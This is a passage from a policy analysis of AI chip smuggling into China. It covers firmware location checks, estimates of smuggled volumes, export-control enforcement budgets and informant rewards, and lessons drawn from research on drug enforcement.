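Location checks might also deter smugglers by making them spend money on evasion. In August 2025 Feldgoise told Marketplace that building location checks into chips could be an effective deterrent. He still expects them to deter some smuggling, but now says it is impossible to know exactly how much.

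### Privacy and trust

Opponents worry that a location check could become a way to spy on customers or switch off their chips. The Center for AI Safety replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and couldn't detect what models the chip was training or what data it was processing. It also points out that chip operators already track more revealing information, such as power consumption.

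This is a good answer to the complaint about spying, because a landmark only has to identify the chip and time its reply, which reveals nothing about the customer's work. The four steps also give no one a way to turn the chip off.

But a foreign buyer has to trust that the firmware does only what its manufacturer says. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at UCLA, told Marketplace that requiring location tracking could backfire if the goal was to preserve American leadership in AI. Buyers who don't trust American chips may turn to Chinese ones. Nvidia could reduce this risk by publishing the firmware's code and letting outside experts examine it.

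Supporters say the alternative could be worse for buyers. The Center for AI Safety argues that without a way to check on chips, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that push customers toward Chinese suppliers and looser rules that smugglers exploit. The November license rule supports this argument, because an honest Thai company that now has to wait for a license might prefer a location check if BIS offered faster approval in exchange. The bill doesn't guarantee that exchange, so the company could end up with both the location check and the wait.

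### Stolen keys and false landmarks

R Street mainly objects that the bill would create an "attack surface", meaning new places for hackers to try to break in. A landmark server is one such place, because someone who controlled it could report false times for any number of chips.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone who has a chip may be able to extract the key that identifies it. Another computer could then use the key to answer location checks in the chip's place from an approved location. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

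Both problems seem manageable. BIS could compare results from several landmarks, so that one compromised server wouldn't decide the outcome. Extracting a key takes skill, and if every chip has a different key, a smuggler has to repeat the work for each one. That would discourage a reseller with 50 servers more than a group with state backing. The check can be worth a few dollars per chip even if it doesn't stop everyone. But investigators shouldn't treat a quick reply as conclusive if they have other evidence against the buyer.

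### Chips already abroad

The March text applies to exports, reexports and transfers of chips, so a server already in a Malaysian data center would be outside the requirement until its owner sold it or changed its use. If Congress passes the bill in December 2026 and Commerce takes the full year, chips shipped during most of 2027 could also be outside it.

Manufacturers could add the location check to many older chips with a firmware update, since the prototype ran on an H100. Honest owners might install it, but owners who have already sent their chips to China won't unless they lose something by refusing. Nvidia could withhold future software updates from chips that don't run the check, but customers would probably see this as a step toward the kill switch that Nvidia says it doesn't have.

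The bill comes too late for most of the chips already in China, but it will matter more as newer chips replace them.

### Chips that don't answer

Attestation needs a powered, connected chip, so it reveals little about what happens to chips between export and installation, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. Many alleged diversions took place in that period. Some legitimate data centers also keep their machines off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety says those sites could have on-site audits instead, which the March text allows.

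A chip's silence can still be a useful clue, especially if it lasts, because honest owners don't usually leave expensive chips in a box for months. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million chips are abroad, and 10,000 of them were smuggled and never answer. If 5% of the other chips are also silent on a given day, BIS has a list of 59,500 chips, of which only 17% were smuggled. If BIS waits three months and only 0.5% of the other chips stay silent the whole time, the list shrinks to 14,950, of which about two-thirds were smuggled.

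BIS could also look at buyers instead of individual chips. If prosecutors are right about the Super Micro case, a requirement to connect each server within, say, 60 days of delivery would have shown that many of Company-1's servers were unaccounted for. Officials would then have had a good reason to visit long before December 2025.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the harder objection that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and better timing would not distinguish the two. To find out who is using a chip that hasn't moved, investigators need the cloud provider's customer records, which the November rule gives them more reason to request. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, a former White House official said the defense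 bill would also make Commerce require licenses for remote access.

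## How many chips are smuggled and how many are stopped

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have moved into China. The most thorough public estimate puts the total through the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its computing power relative to one Nvidia H100. Criminal charges cover perhaps a fifth of that amount, and publicly reported seizures cover less than 1%.

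The estimate is from *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the country's AI computing power at the median, a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

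These shares leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Grunewald (2026) thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

### Two estimates of the same chips

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then be sold in China. Epoch AI estimated the volume at each stage separately, since the two totals should roughly agree.

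The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and news reports. It excludes attempts that are known to have failed. Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power on the list:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
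| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Total, as Epoch AI rounds it | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers got there, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly couldn't account for. It also assumed that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate. Then it scaled the result up to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. In simplified form, the calculation is

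smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

Using the midpoints of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed lowers the list's total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and the accuracy discount lowers it further to about 152,000. If a quarter of all smuggling has been discovered, about 610,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled altogether.

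Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain number and works out the total. The spread of the totals gives the range. The median on the diversion side was about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In mid-2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have restricted chips. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, which would raise the total to about 146,000. A few very large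 dealers could make the total much higher.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 allows for larger dealers. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China from April to July, and the Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in those months. One dealer reportedly sold $400 million worth. Epoch AI's resale estimate for the two years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

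Epoch AI calculated its final figure by averaging the two estimates draw by draw, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, which was the lower of the two. The resulting median of 660,000 is still closer to the higher estimate, because both distributions have a long tail of very high totals and averaging lets those tails pull the median up.

Averaging also narrows the range, because a very low draw on one side is usually paired with a more ordinary draw on the other. This is reasonable if the errors on the two sides are unrelated, but five cases appear on both the diversion and resale lists, and both sides rely heavily on reporting from the same few newspapers. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

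### The assumptions that matter most

The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median for this share is about 25%, but the main text gives a range of 10% to 80% and a footnote gives 10% to 60%. In the simplified calculation, a share of 10% produces a total of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 60% produces about 250,000 and 80% produces 190,000.

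No one has measured what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other illegal trades because a smuggler who is caught once often leaves records of earlier shipments.

The rate could be even higher if investigators have already found the biggest networks, because the remaining ones would then be mostly small. But CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* cites reporting by The Information that, before the 2024 election, at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had each handled deals worth more than $100 million. Only a few of the American cases made public since then are that large.

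Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who compared location checks, describes the same problem to Tavenner, saying it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, seems to expect the higher figure. Senator Cotton's office (2026) quotes him saying that BIS catches significant smuggling but is "concerned it’s just the tip of the iceberg".

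The estimate also depends heavily on whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company late that year and found about 86,000 of them, leaving the 50,000 on Epoch AI's list unaccounted for. According to Grunewald, Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. If none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, the result of the simplified calculation falls from 610,000 to about 430,000.

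But Grunewald cites a more recent report in The Information, based on two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. They said she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It's unclear how many of these Megaspeed bought. Megaspeed denies smuggling anything, and an account from two anonymous people is much weaker evidence than shipping records. But if the account is even half right, Epoch AI's list is missing one of the largest operations.

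### Chips, computing power and years

Published figures on smuggling can look further apart than they are because some are given in chips and others in computing power. Under Epoch AI's conversion, an A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 counts as more than two H100s. The table shows median estimates. Its combined rows use a 2024 estimate by CNAS, the think tank that proposed a chip registry, and a 2025 projection by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

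| Source | Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | Chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Epoch AI | Chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly figures don't add up exactly to the totals because the sum of two medians isn't usually the median of the sum.

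Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their computing power tripled. Smugglers had switched to Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI thinks made up about half of the 2025 total.

Tavenner's article for CSET cites an estimate of "over 450,000" smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. The source is probably Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips. If so, the figure covers the same chips as the 660,000 H100-equivalents, and the two are not competing estimates. ChinaTalk's similar figure of 452,000 is probably not the source, because it measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

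*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the AI training compute China acquired that year. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

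CNAS warned that the share could be much larger from 2025 on, and Epoch AI's estimate supports this. But the two shares aren't directly comparable, because CNAS measured what China acquired in one year and Epoch AI measured everything China had by the end of 2025.

The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's method and some of its numbers. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, also gave feedback on Epoch AI's. The agreement between the estimates therefore mainly reflects their similar assumptions.

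Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI analysis, compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could easily produce such a gap, because exporters in Malaysia had good reason to declare the servers as something else. Importers in China had little reason to hide them, since Chinese customs would admit them once the duty was paid.

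The missing $3.2 billion, from one country alone, would buy roughly 100,000 to 140,000 chips, or between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's two-year chip count. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, goods that pass through a free trade zone may not appear in the exporter's statistics. Some of the servers also may not have contained AI chips. The gap makes an estimate of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips more believable but doesn't prove it.

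None of these estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI doesn't predict whether smuggling will keep growing, because the United States has loosened some controls and broken up several large operations.

### What purchase records show and miss

Some Chinese universities and government bodies that buy restricted chips publish their tenders and contracts, sometimes naming the chip model. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, used these documents in *Covert Compute*, released in September.

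C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. The buyers were spread across the country, from Beijing to Kunming, and most had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. Many of the chips were part of large orders for other equipment, which makes them harder for American officials to spot. The sellers were often regional companies with no established license to sell Nvidia products.

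An earlier C4ADS fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives four examples. A state research institute for telecommunications bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to run a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. The other two examples are networking and server equipment for a Peking University hospital and a facial recognition server for Minzu University of China, and neither names an AI chip.

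A restricted chip in one of these contracts wasn't necessarily smuggled. Nvidia could sell A100s to China until October 2022 and A800s for about a year longer, so a dealer may still have had some that were bought legally. An H100 is stronger evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia never had general permission to sell it there.

C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 per shipment, which is less than the price of one new eight-chip server. The gap in the Malaysian trade statistics is about 240 times as large as that total. The difference is probably because C4ADS counted only shipments whose papers named the chips, which leaves out any that smugglers declared as "computer components".

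C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and a comparison with Epoch AI's estimate supports this. If smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, the 56 chips in the contracts are about one in 2,700 of those that arrived over a similar length of time. The largest buyers are probably private companies, which don't publish their contracts. Senator Cotton's office cites a US official's statement that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips in China.

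Private buyers sometimes appear in other kinds of paperwork. According to Chinese financing documents reported by Bloomberg and described by Grunewald, the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Costello (2026) did a much larger study of official purchases for WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese business records. The study covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and state-owned firms. Nvidia's A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s appeared in the records after each new round of American restrictions. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off the Chinese military's supply.

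These records are getting harder to interpret now that the United States licenses some H200s for China. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026. The university is on a US export blacklist, so it shouldn't have received the chips without permission, but the contract alone doesn't prove that smugglers brought them into China.

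### Goods in charges, goods seized and sales prevented

Prosecutors usually describe smuggled goods by value, so comparing their cases with Epoch AI's estimate requires a price per chip. The Wire China reports that Lenovo's first sale in the Houston case was 60 eight-chip H100 boards for $10.8 million, or $22,500 per chip. The table uses this price to estimate the number of chips in the three largest American cases and the number equivalent to the goods and cash that the government seized in Operation Gatekeeper.

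| | Value | H100s at $22,500 each | Share of 660,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged: Super Micro | $2.5 billion | 111,000 | 17% |
| Charged: Los Angeles arrest, October 2026 | $300 million | 13,000 | 2% |
| Charged: Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million | 7,000 | 1% |
| Charged: total | $2.96 billion | 132,000 | 20% |
| Seized: Operation Gatekeeper | $50 million | 2,200 | 0.3% |

The charged cases equal 45% of the low end of Epoch AI's range and 8% of the high end. Adding Singapore's $390 million fraud case would raise them to about 23% of the median. The Tampa case and the earlier Los Angeles case barely change that share.

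The result depends on how much of the Super Micro total went to China. If it was only the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors tied to a few weeks in 2025, the American cases come to about 6.5% of the median. But prosecutors now put the diverted servers at roughly $2.5 billion or more, and Grunewald gives a practical reason to believe that most of them didn't stay with the buyer, which Bloomberg identified as a Bangkok firm. That many servers would need over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

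The price is also approximate. A complete server costs more per chip than a bare board, but about half of the Super Micro chips were probably B200s, which are much faster. With Epoch AI's own conversion for the Super Micro case, the three American cases make up about 24% of the median.

These percentages are partly circular. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling had come to light and scaled up from many of the same cases, so dividing the cases by its estimate was bound to give a similar fraction. The comparison between charges and seizures doesn't use the estimate, so it avoids this problem. The $50 million is less than 2% of the $2.96 billion, and some of it was cash.

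Other seizures add little. Malaysian customs has seized about $25 million worth of servers, but officials haven't named the maker of the chips in the October shipment, which may not have been bound for China (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*). In the Taiwanese case, 56 servers stayed in Taiwan, and American agents stopped 50 H200s in the Tampa case. If each Taiwanese server is worth around $400,000, all known seizures and stopped shipments total roughly $100 million, or about 4,400 H100s at the Houston price.

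Criminal charges cover far more chips than investigators have seized because investigators usually discover a network after its chips have gone. An arrest can still prevent later shipments by the same people. Feldgoise says stopping all smuggling would be impossible, and that enforcement aims to find and break up large rings so that fewer chips are diverted in future. By that standard, the Super Micro case could be a success even if investigators recover no servers.

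Sellers also stop some shipments by refusing to sell. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case against three men whom prosecutors charged in March 2026. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained restricted chips. A company's compliance checks blocked the order, which was worth more than three times what the government seized in Operation Gatekeeper.

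Prosecutors say the men were undeterred and tried to buy another 500 servers. That attempt also failed, but a different buyer might have found a less careful seller. A broker on Epoch AI's list placed a $120 million order, large enough that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

The shipments that enforcement deters are the hardest to count, because someone who decides not to smuggle leaves no record. Prices in China give a rough indication. Epoch AI says that smuggled hardware can sell there for one and a half to two times its original price, and one order worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Part of the markup covers middlemen and the risk of getting caught, so the controls raise costs for Chinese buyers. But Greg Thomas, whose company monitors the gray market for chips, told Gerut that "the money is just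 too good." The markup could earn a smuggler $11,000 to $22,500 on a single H100, before expenses.

### BIS's money and staff

BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million in 2024, according to CSIS. It used them to enforce controls on hundreds of kinds of technology, against China and other countries. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had added a lot of work, because American parts kept turning up in Russian missiles.

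CNAS puts BIS's budget for 2025 at $191 million and uses a figure of $55 million a year for enforcement. It estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice the enforcement figure. At the Houston price, the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025 would have cost nearly $11 billion.

The White House asked for $313 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of $122 million. Gerut reports that Congress approved an increase of $44 million, a little over a third of the increase requested, which would bring the total to about $235 million. The money is for fighting illegal technology exports. Congress also provided for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The one in Taiwan should be especially useful, since most Nvidia chips come from there.

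The $450 million request for fiscal 2027 includes 1,077 positions, roughly double the existing workforce. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in export cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years, so even if Congress funds the full request, an agent hired in 2027 may not see a case reach court until around 2030. The November 2026 license rule will also take up some of the new staff's time.

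Money from penalties is growing faster than the budget. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology that went to China illegally, but most of that was unrelated to AI chips. The largest penalty was $252 million against Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Most of the rest came from a settlement with Cadence over design software.

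The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. A fine that large matters to any company with a business to protect, but very little to a reseller who has already emptied the bank account and closed the company, the more common kind of defendant in chip cases. CNAS argues that a bigger BIS would probably pay for itself through fines, which may be true for the government as a whole. But the fines go to the Treasury, so BIS still has to ask Congress for the money.

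### Paying informants and hiring auditors

Tips helped start the cases in New Jersey and Singapore, and as far as anyone knows the informants weren't paid. CNAS recommends a reward program like the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The SEC gives informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties their tips lead to. It has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, so the tips led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar program for export violations.

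At the SEC's rates, an employee who reported a case as large as Applied Materials could earn $25 million to $76 million, much more than a smuggler could plausibly pay a warehouse worker to keep quiet. Rewards would work less well against small resellers, because a percentage of a fine that nobody can collect is worth nothing. Congress could solve this by letting BIS pay informants from the chips and cash it seizes. The $50 million seized in Operation Gatekeeper would have covered a reward of $5 million to $15 million at the same rates.

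CNAS also suggests letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they already can when a contractor defrauds the government. Such suits could cover violations that BIS lacks the staff to pursue, but bad ones could expose a secret investigation unless prosecutors had the power to stop them.

Exporters or buyers should easily be able to pay for the BIS-accredited private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald propose. If an audit of 2,000 servers cost $100,000, a made-up figure, it would add less than 0.02% to the servers' price of roughly $700 million.

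Making the results trustworthy is harder. Nvidia audited Megaspeed, its own customer, at the US government's request, and hasn't said how many of the 50,000 missing chips it found in the additional warehouses. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. There may be an innocent explanation, such as servers held under another company's name, but BIS could check it far more easily if its rules required every auditor to report the serial number and location of each chip they counted.

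## How far chip enforcement resembles drug enforcement

Known seizures are less than 1% of the estimated trade in smuggled AI chips, so a large smuggler can treat a lost shipment as a business expense. Economists have described drug traffickers in much the same way since the 1980s. If the two trades work alike, their research could help predict how more arrests and seizures would affect the chip trade.

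### Who makes the comparison

The comparison is usually made in passing, and hardly anyone has argued for it at length. In GamersNexus' documentary *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the presenter Steve Burke says, "Where there's prohibition, there's smuggling." TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* likewise treats an underground trade as the usual result of keeping something from people who desperately want it. The U.S. Department of Justice said that Operation Gatekeeper had disrupted a "trafficking network". All three descriptions would apply equally to smuggling alcohol in the 1920s and smuggling cocaine.

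Burke also points out that in China the chip trade, unlike the drug trade, is "just a market". Asia Financial reports that buying or selling the chips isn't illegal there. A shopkeeper in Shenzhen can face the death penalty for selling heroin but has little to fear from the police for selling an H100. This difference matters because most of the price of an illegal drug comes from the risks dealers take near the end of the supply chain.

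### Enforcement as a tax

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the standard economic account in *Risks and Prices* (1986). Drug dealers are in business to make money, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers, much as a shop passes on a tax. Those costs include lost drugs and cash, as well as the extra pay that dealers want for risking prison or injury.

A simplified version of the model looks like this:

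price needed = cost ÷ (1 − s) + R ÷ n

Here s is the share of shipments that officials seize, R is the money a smuggler wants each year for risking prison, and n is the number of units the smuggler delivers in a year. If officials seize 20% of shipments, a smuggler who buys 100 chips has 80 to sell, and each of those must bring in 25% more to cover the loss. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) uses a seizure rate of one third as an illustration. At that rate, each chip sold must bring in 50% more.

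The more a person sells, the less prison risk adds to the price of each unit. Caulkins and Reuter imagine a smuggler who wants $5 million a year for the risk and moves 500 kilograms of cocaine, which adds $10 to the price of each gram. A street dealer who wants $50,000 but sells half a kilogram has to add $100 a gram. Suppose a chip smuggler also wanted $5 million and moved 1,600 chips a year, the middle figure in Epoch AI's model of dealers in China. That would add about $3,100, or 14%, to the price of a $22,500 H100. For a network moving 20,000 chips, the same $5 million would add about 1%, so the same prison sentence deters a big operation much less.

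Epoch AI says smuggled hardware can sell in China for one and a half to two times its original price, or $33,750 to $45,000 for that H100. If the whole markup covered losses from seizures, officials would have to be seizing between a third and half of all shipments. They seize far fewer, so most of the markup must go to middlemen, compensation for risk and the profit from selling scarce goods.

Smugglers can therefore lose many chips and still make a profit. If prison risk adds $3,100 per chip and smugglers have no other expenses, the seizure rate would have to reach about 27% to wipe out the profit at the bottom of the price range, and 46% at the top. Middlemen and shipping would lower both figures. Even so, a modest rise in seizures would probably reduce smugglers' profits without stopping many of them.

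But each seizure should hurt a chip smuggler more than a cocaine smuggler. By Caulkins and Reuter's figures, a pure kilogram of cocaine costs about $2,400 when it leaves Colombia and about $122,000 at retail in the United States. If officials seized 40% of exports, replacing the lost cocaine would add $1,600 to the cost of each kilogram that got through, a little over 1% of the retail price. At the same seizure rate, replacing lost H100s would add $15,000 to the cost of each chip that got through, two-thirds of its original price. The chip smuggler also has to persuade another legitimate seller to supply the replacements.

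### The price jump of 2026

In 2023, vendors in Shenzhen had only small numbers of A100s to sell and were asking $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to The Japan Times (2023). Epoch AI's later range suggests that markups stayed at about that level or fell as the trade grew.

Prices then rose sharply. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* cites a Financial Times report that servers with five-year-old A100s had roughly tripled in price since late the previous year, to as much as $82,000. According to TechSpot, the price of Nvidia's DGX B300, a server with eight Blackwell chips, rose from $589,000 to about $1.1 million in six months. Each server that Malaysia seized in October was worth roughly $400,000. If a DGX B300 costs that much in the lawful market, its black market price went from about one and a half times the lawful price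 to nearly three times.

This is probably the best evidence so far that enforcement can make smuggled chips scarcer. But the American crackdown coincided with a Chinese customs freeze on legally approved chips, and both pushed buyers toward the same limited supply. Nobody has separated the two effects, and Chinese demand for computing power may also have grown.

Higher prices can increase smugglers' revenue. If the price doubles and customers buy 30% fewer chips, smugglers take in 40% more money. In drug policy this is a serious drawback, because some users steal to pay for drugs and the extra money goes to criminals. For export controls it is partly a benefit. A Chinese AI company with a fixed budget gets half as many chips when the price doubles, and the US government cares mainly about how much computing power the company has. The extra revenue may still attract new smugglers.

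### Drug prices, routes and leaders

Evidence from drug enforcement gives little reason to expect prices to keep rising as penalties get tougher. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment in the United States was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. Over the same period, the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by three quarters. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) conclude that prohibition raises prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but find little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further. They warn that the studies are few and have serious problems.

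Even large seizures have not made cocaine scarce for long. The United Nations drug office estimated in the late 2000s that governments were seizing around 40% of the world's cocaine and around a fifth of its opiates. These estimates are rough, partly because nobody knows exactly how much traffickers produce and seized drugs are often diluted. In Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990, losses from seized drugs and other assets accounted for only 8% to 11%. Compensation for the risk of prison accounted for 24%, and for the risk of violence 33%.

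Chip smuggling doesn't seem to be violent, but smugglers can't call the police when their goods go missing. In Operation Gatekeeper, the owners of the goods were willing to pay a supposed thief $1 million to get them back.

Caulkins and Reuter offer one explanation for falling drug prices that applies well to chips. A smuggler's risk depends on the amount of enforcement per kilogram, so if a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram falls by half. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the computing power smuggled into China tripled between 2024 and 2025, while BIS's budget barely changed. Enforcement spending per unit of smuggled computing power therefore fell by about two-thirds.

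The same reasoning suggests that preventing an illegal market from forming takes less effort than shrinking a large one. A small market has few dealers, so police can devote more effort to each. New high-level dealers also tend to learn the trade from existing ones, so an early arrest can prevent several other people from becoming high-level dealers. CNAS (2023) predicted that chip smuggling would become larger and more organized. If the drug research applies to chips, enforcement would have taken the least effort in the year or two after the first controls in 2022.

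Drug routes have shifted repeatedly under pressure. Miami was a main entry point for cocaine in 1980, but the border with Mexico had replaced it by 1990. Four regions have each been the main supplier of heroin to the United States at some point. Chip sellers are changing routes too. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) reports that they began redirecting shipments through Europe in late 2025, with Hong Kong as the way into China. BIS's November license rule for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries doesn't cover that route.

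Arresting leaders hasn't worked much better. In 1995 police captured six of the seven top leaders of Colombia's Cali cartel. But Colombian organizations continued to dominate the international cocaine trade, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's history of its work from 1999 to 2003 (DEA 2026). Caulkins and Reuter found no clear case in which arresting many dealers at once disrupted a drug market.

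Drug enforcement has had at least one credible success against a small group. The supply of LSD in the United States dried up around 2001 after the authorities imprisoned a few key producers. Chip smuggling may be more like LSD than cocaine in this respect, since two alleged operations account for about 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of known cases. But big cases are more likely to be discovered, and there could be dozens of smaller networks ready to take over their customers.

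A seizure can give investigators useful evidence as well as the goods. Police in Vancouver seized about 100 kilograms of heroin in September 2000, with no detectable effect on the local market over the next month. But the evidence led to a front company in Fiji, and police dismantled it and seized another 357 kilograms in October. Some experts credit this operation with starting Australia's heroin shortage, during which the price tripled and overdoses fell by as much as 80%, but others disagree. If the operation did cause the shortage, finding the front company mattered more than seizing the first shipment, which is a good reason to follow the paperwork after a chip seizure.

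### The methamphetamine shock of 1995

The closest precedent in drug enforcement for controlling chips may be a crackdown on legal suppliers. Illegal laboratories make methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, the active ingredient in many cold medicines. These precursors are hard to make without a large industrial plant, so they come from relatively few producers. In 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers thought to provide more than half of the precursors used for methamphetamine nationwide.

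In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that a crackdown on methamphetamine supply tripled the drug's price and cut its purity from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Dobkin and Nicosia also found that after four months, methamphetamine cost no more than before the shutdown. Purity, arrests, and hospital and treatment admissions took longer to recover but were close to normal within 18 months.

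Producers recovered because they found other sources. A 1988 law had regulated bulk powder but not tablets, and a 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets. A further law in 1996 exempted blister packs. Each federal law pushed producers toward something it didn't cover, and many ended up buying ordinary cold medicine. Some also looked for supplies abroad. DEA (2021) describes an 18-month investigation into Canadian pseudoephedrine that led to 78 arrests in 2003.

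States then began controlling the medicine at the pharmacy counter. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 of them passed laws that limited purchases, and most also required buyers to show identification. In 24 states, shops had to keep a logbook of purchasers. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the laws' different starting dates to compare states before and after the change, and estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. They found no evidence that the price rose or consumption changed, probably because people bought methamphetamine elsewhere. Imports from Mexico increased at about the same time.

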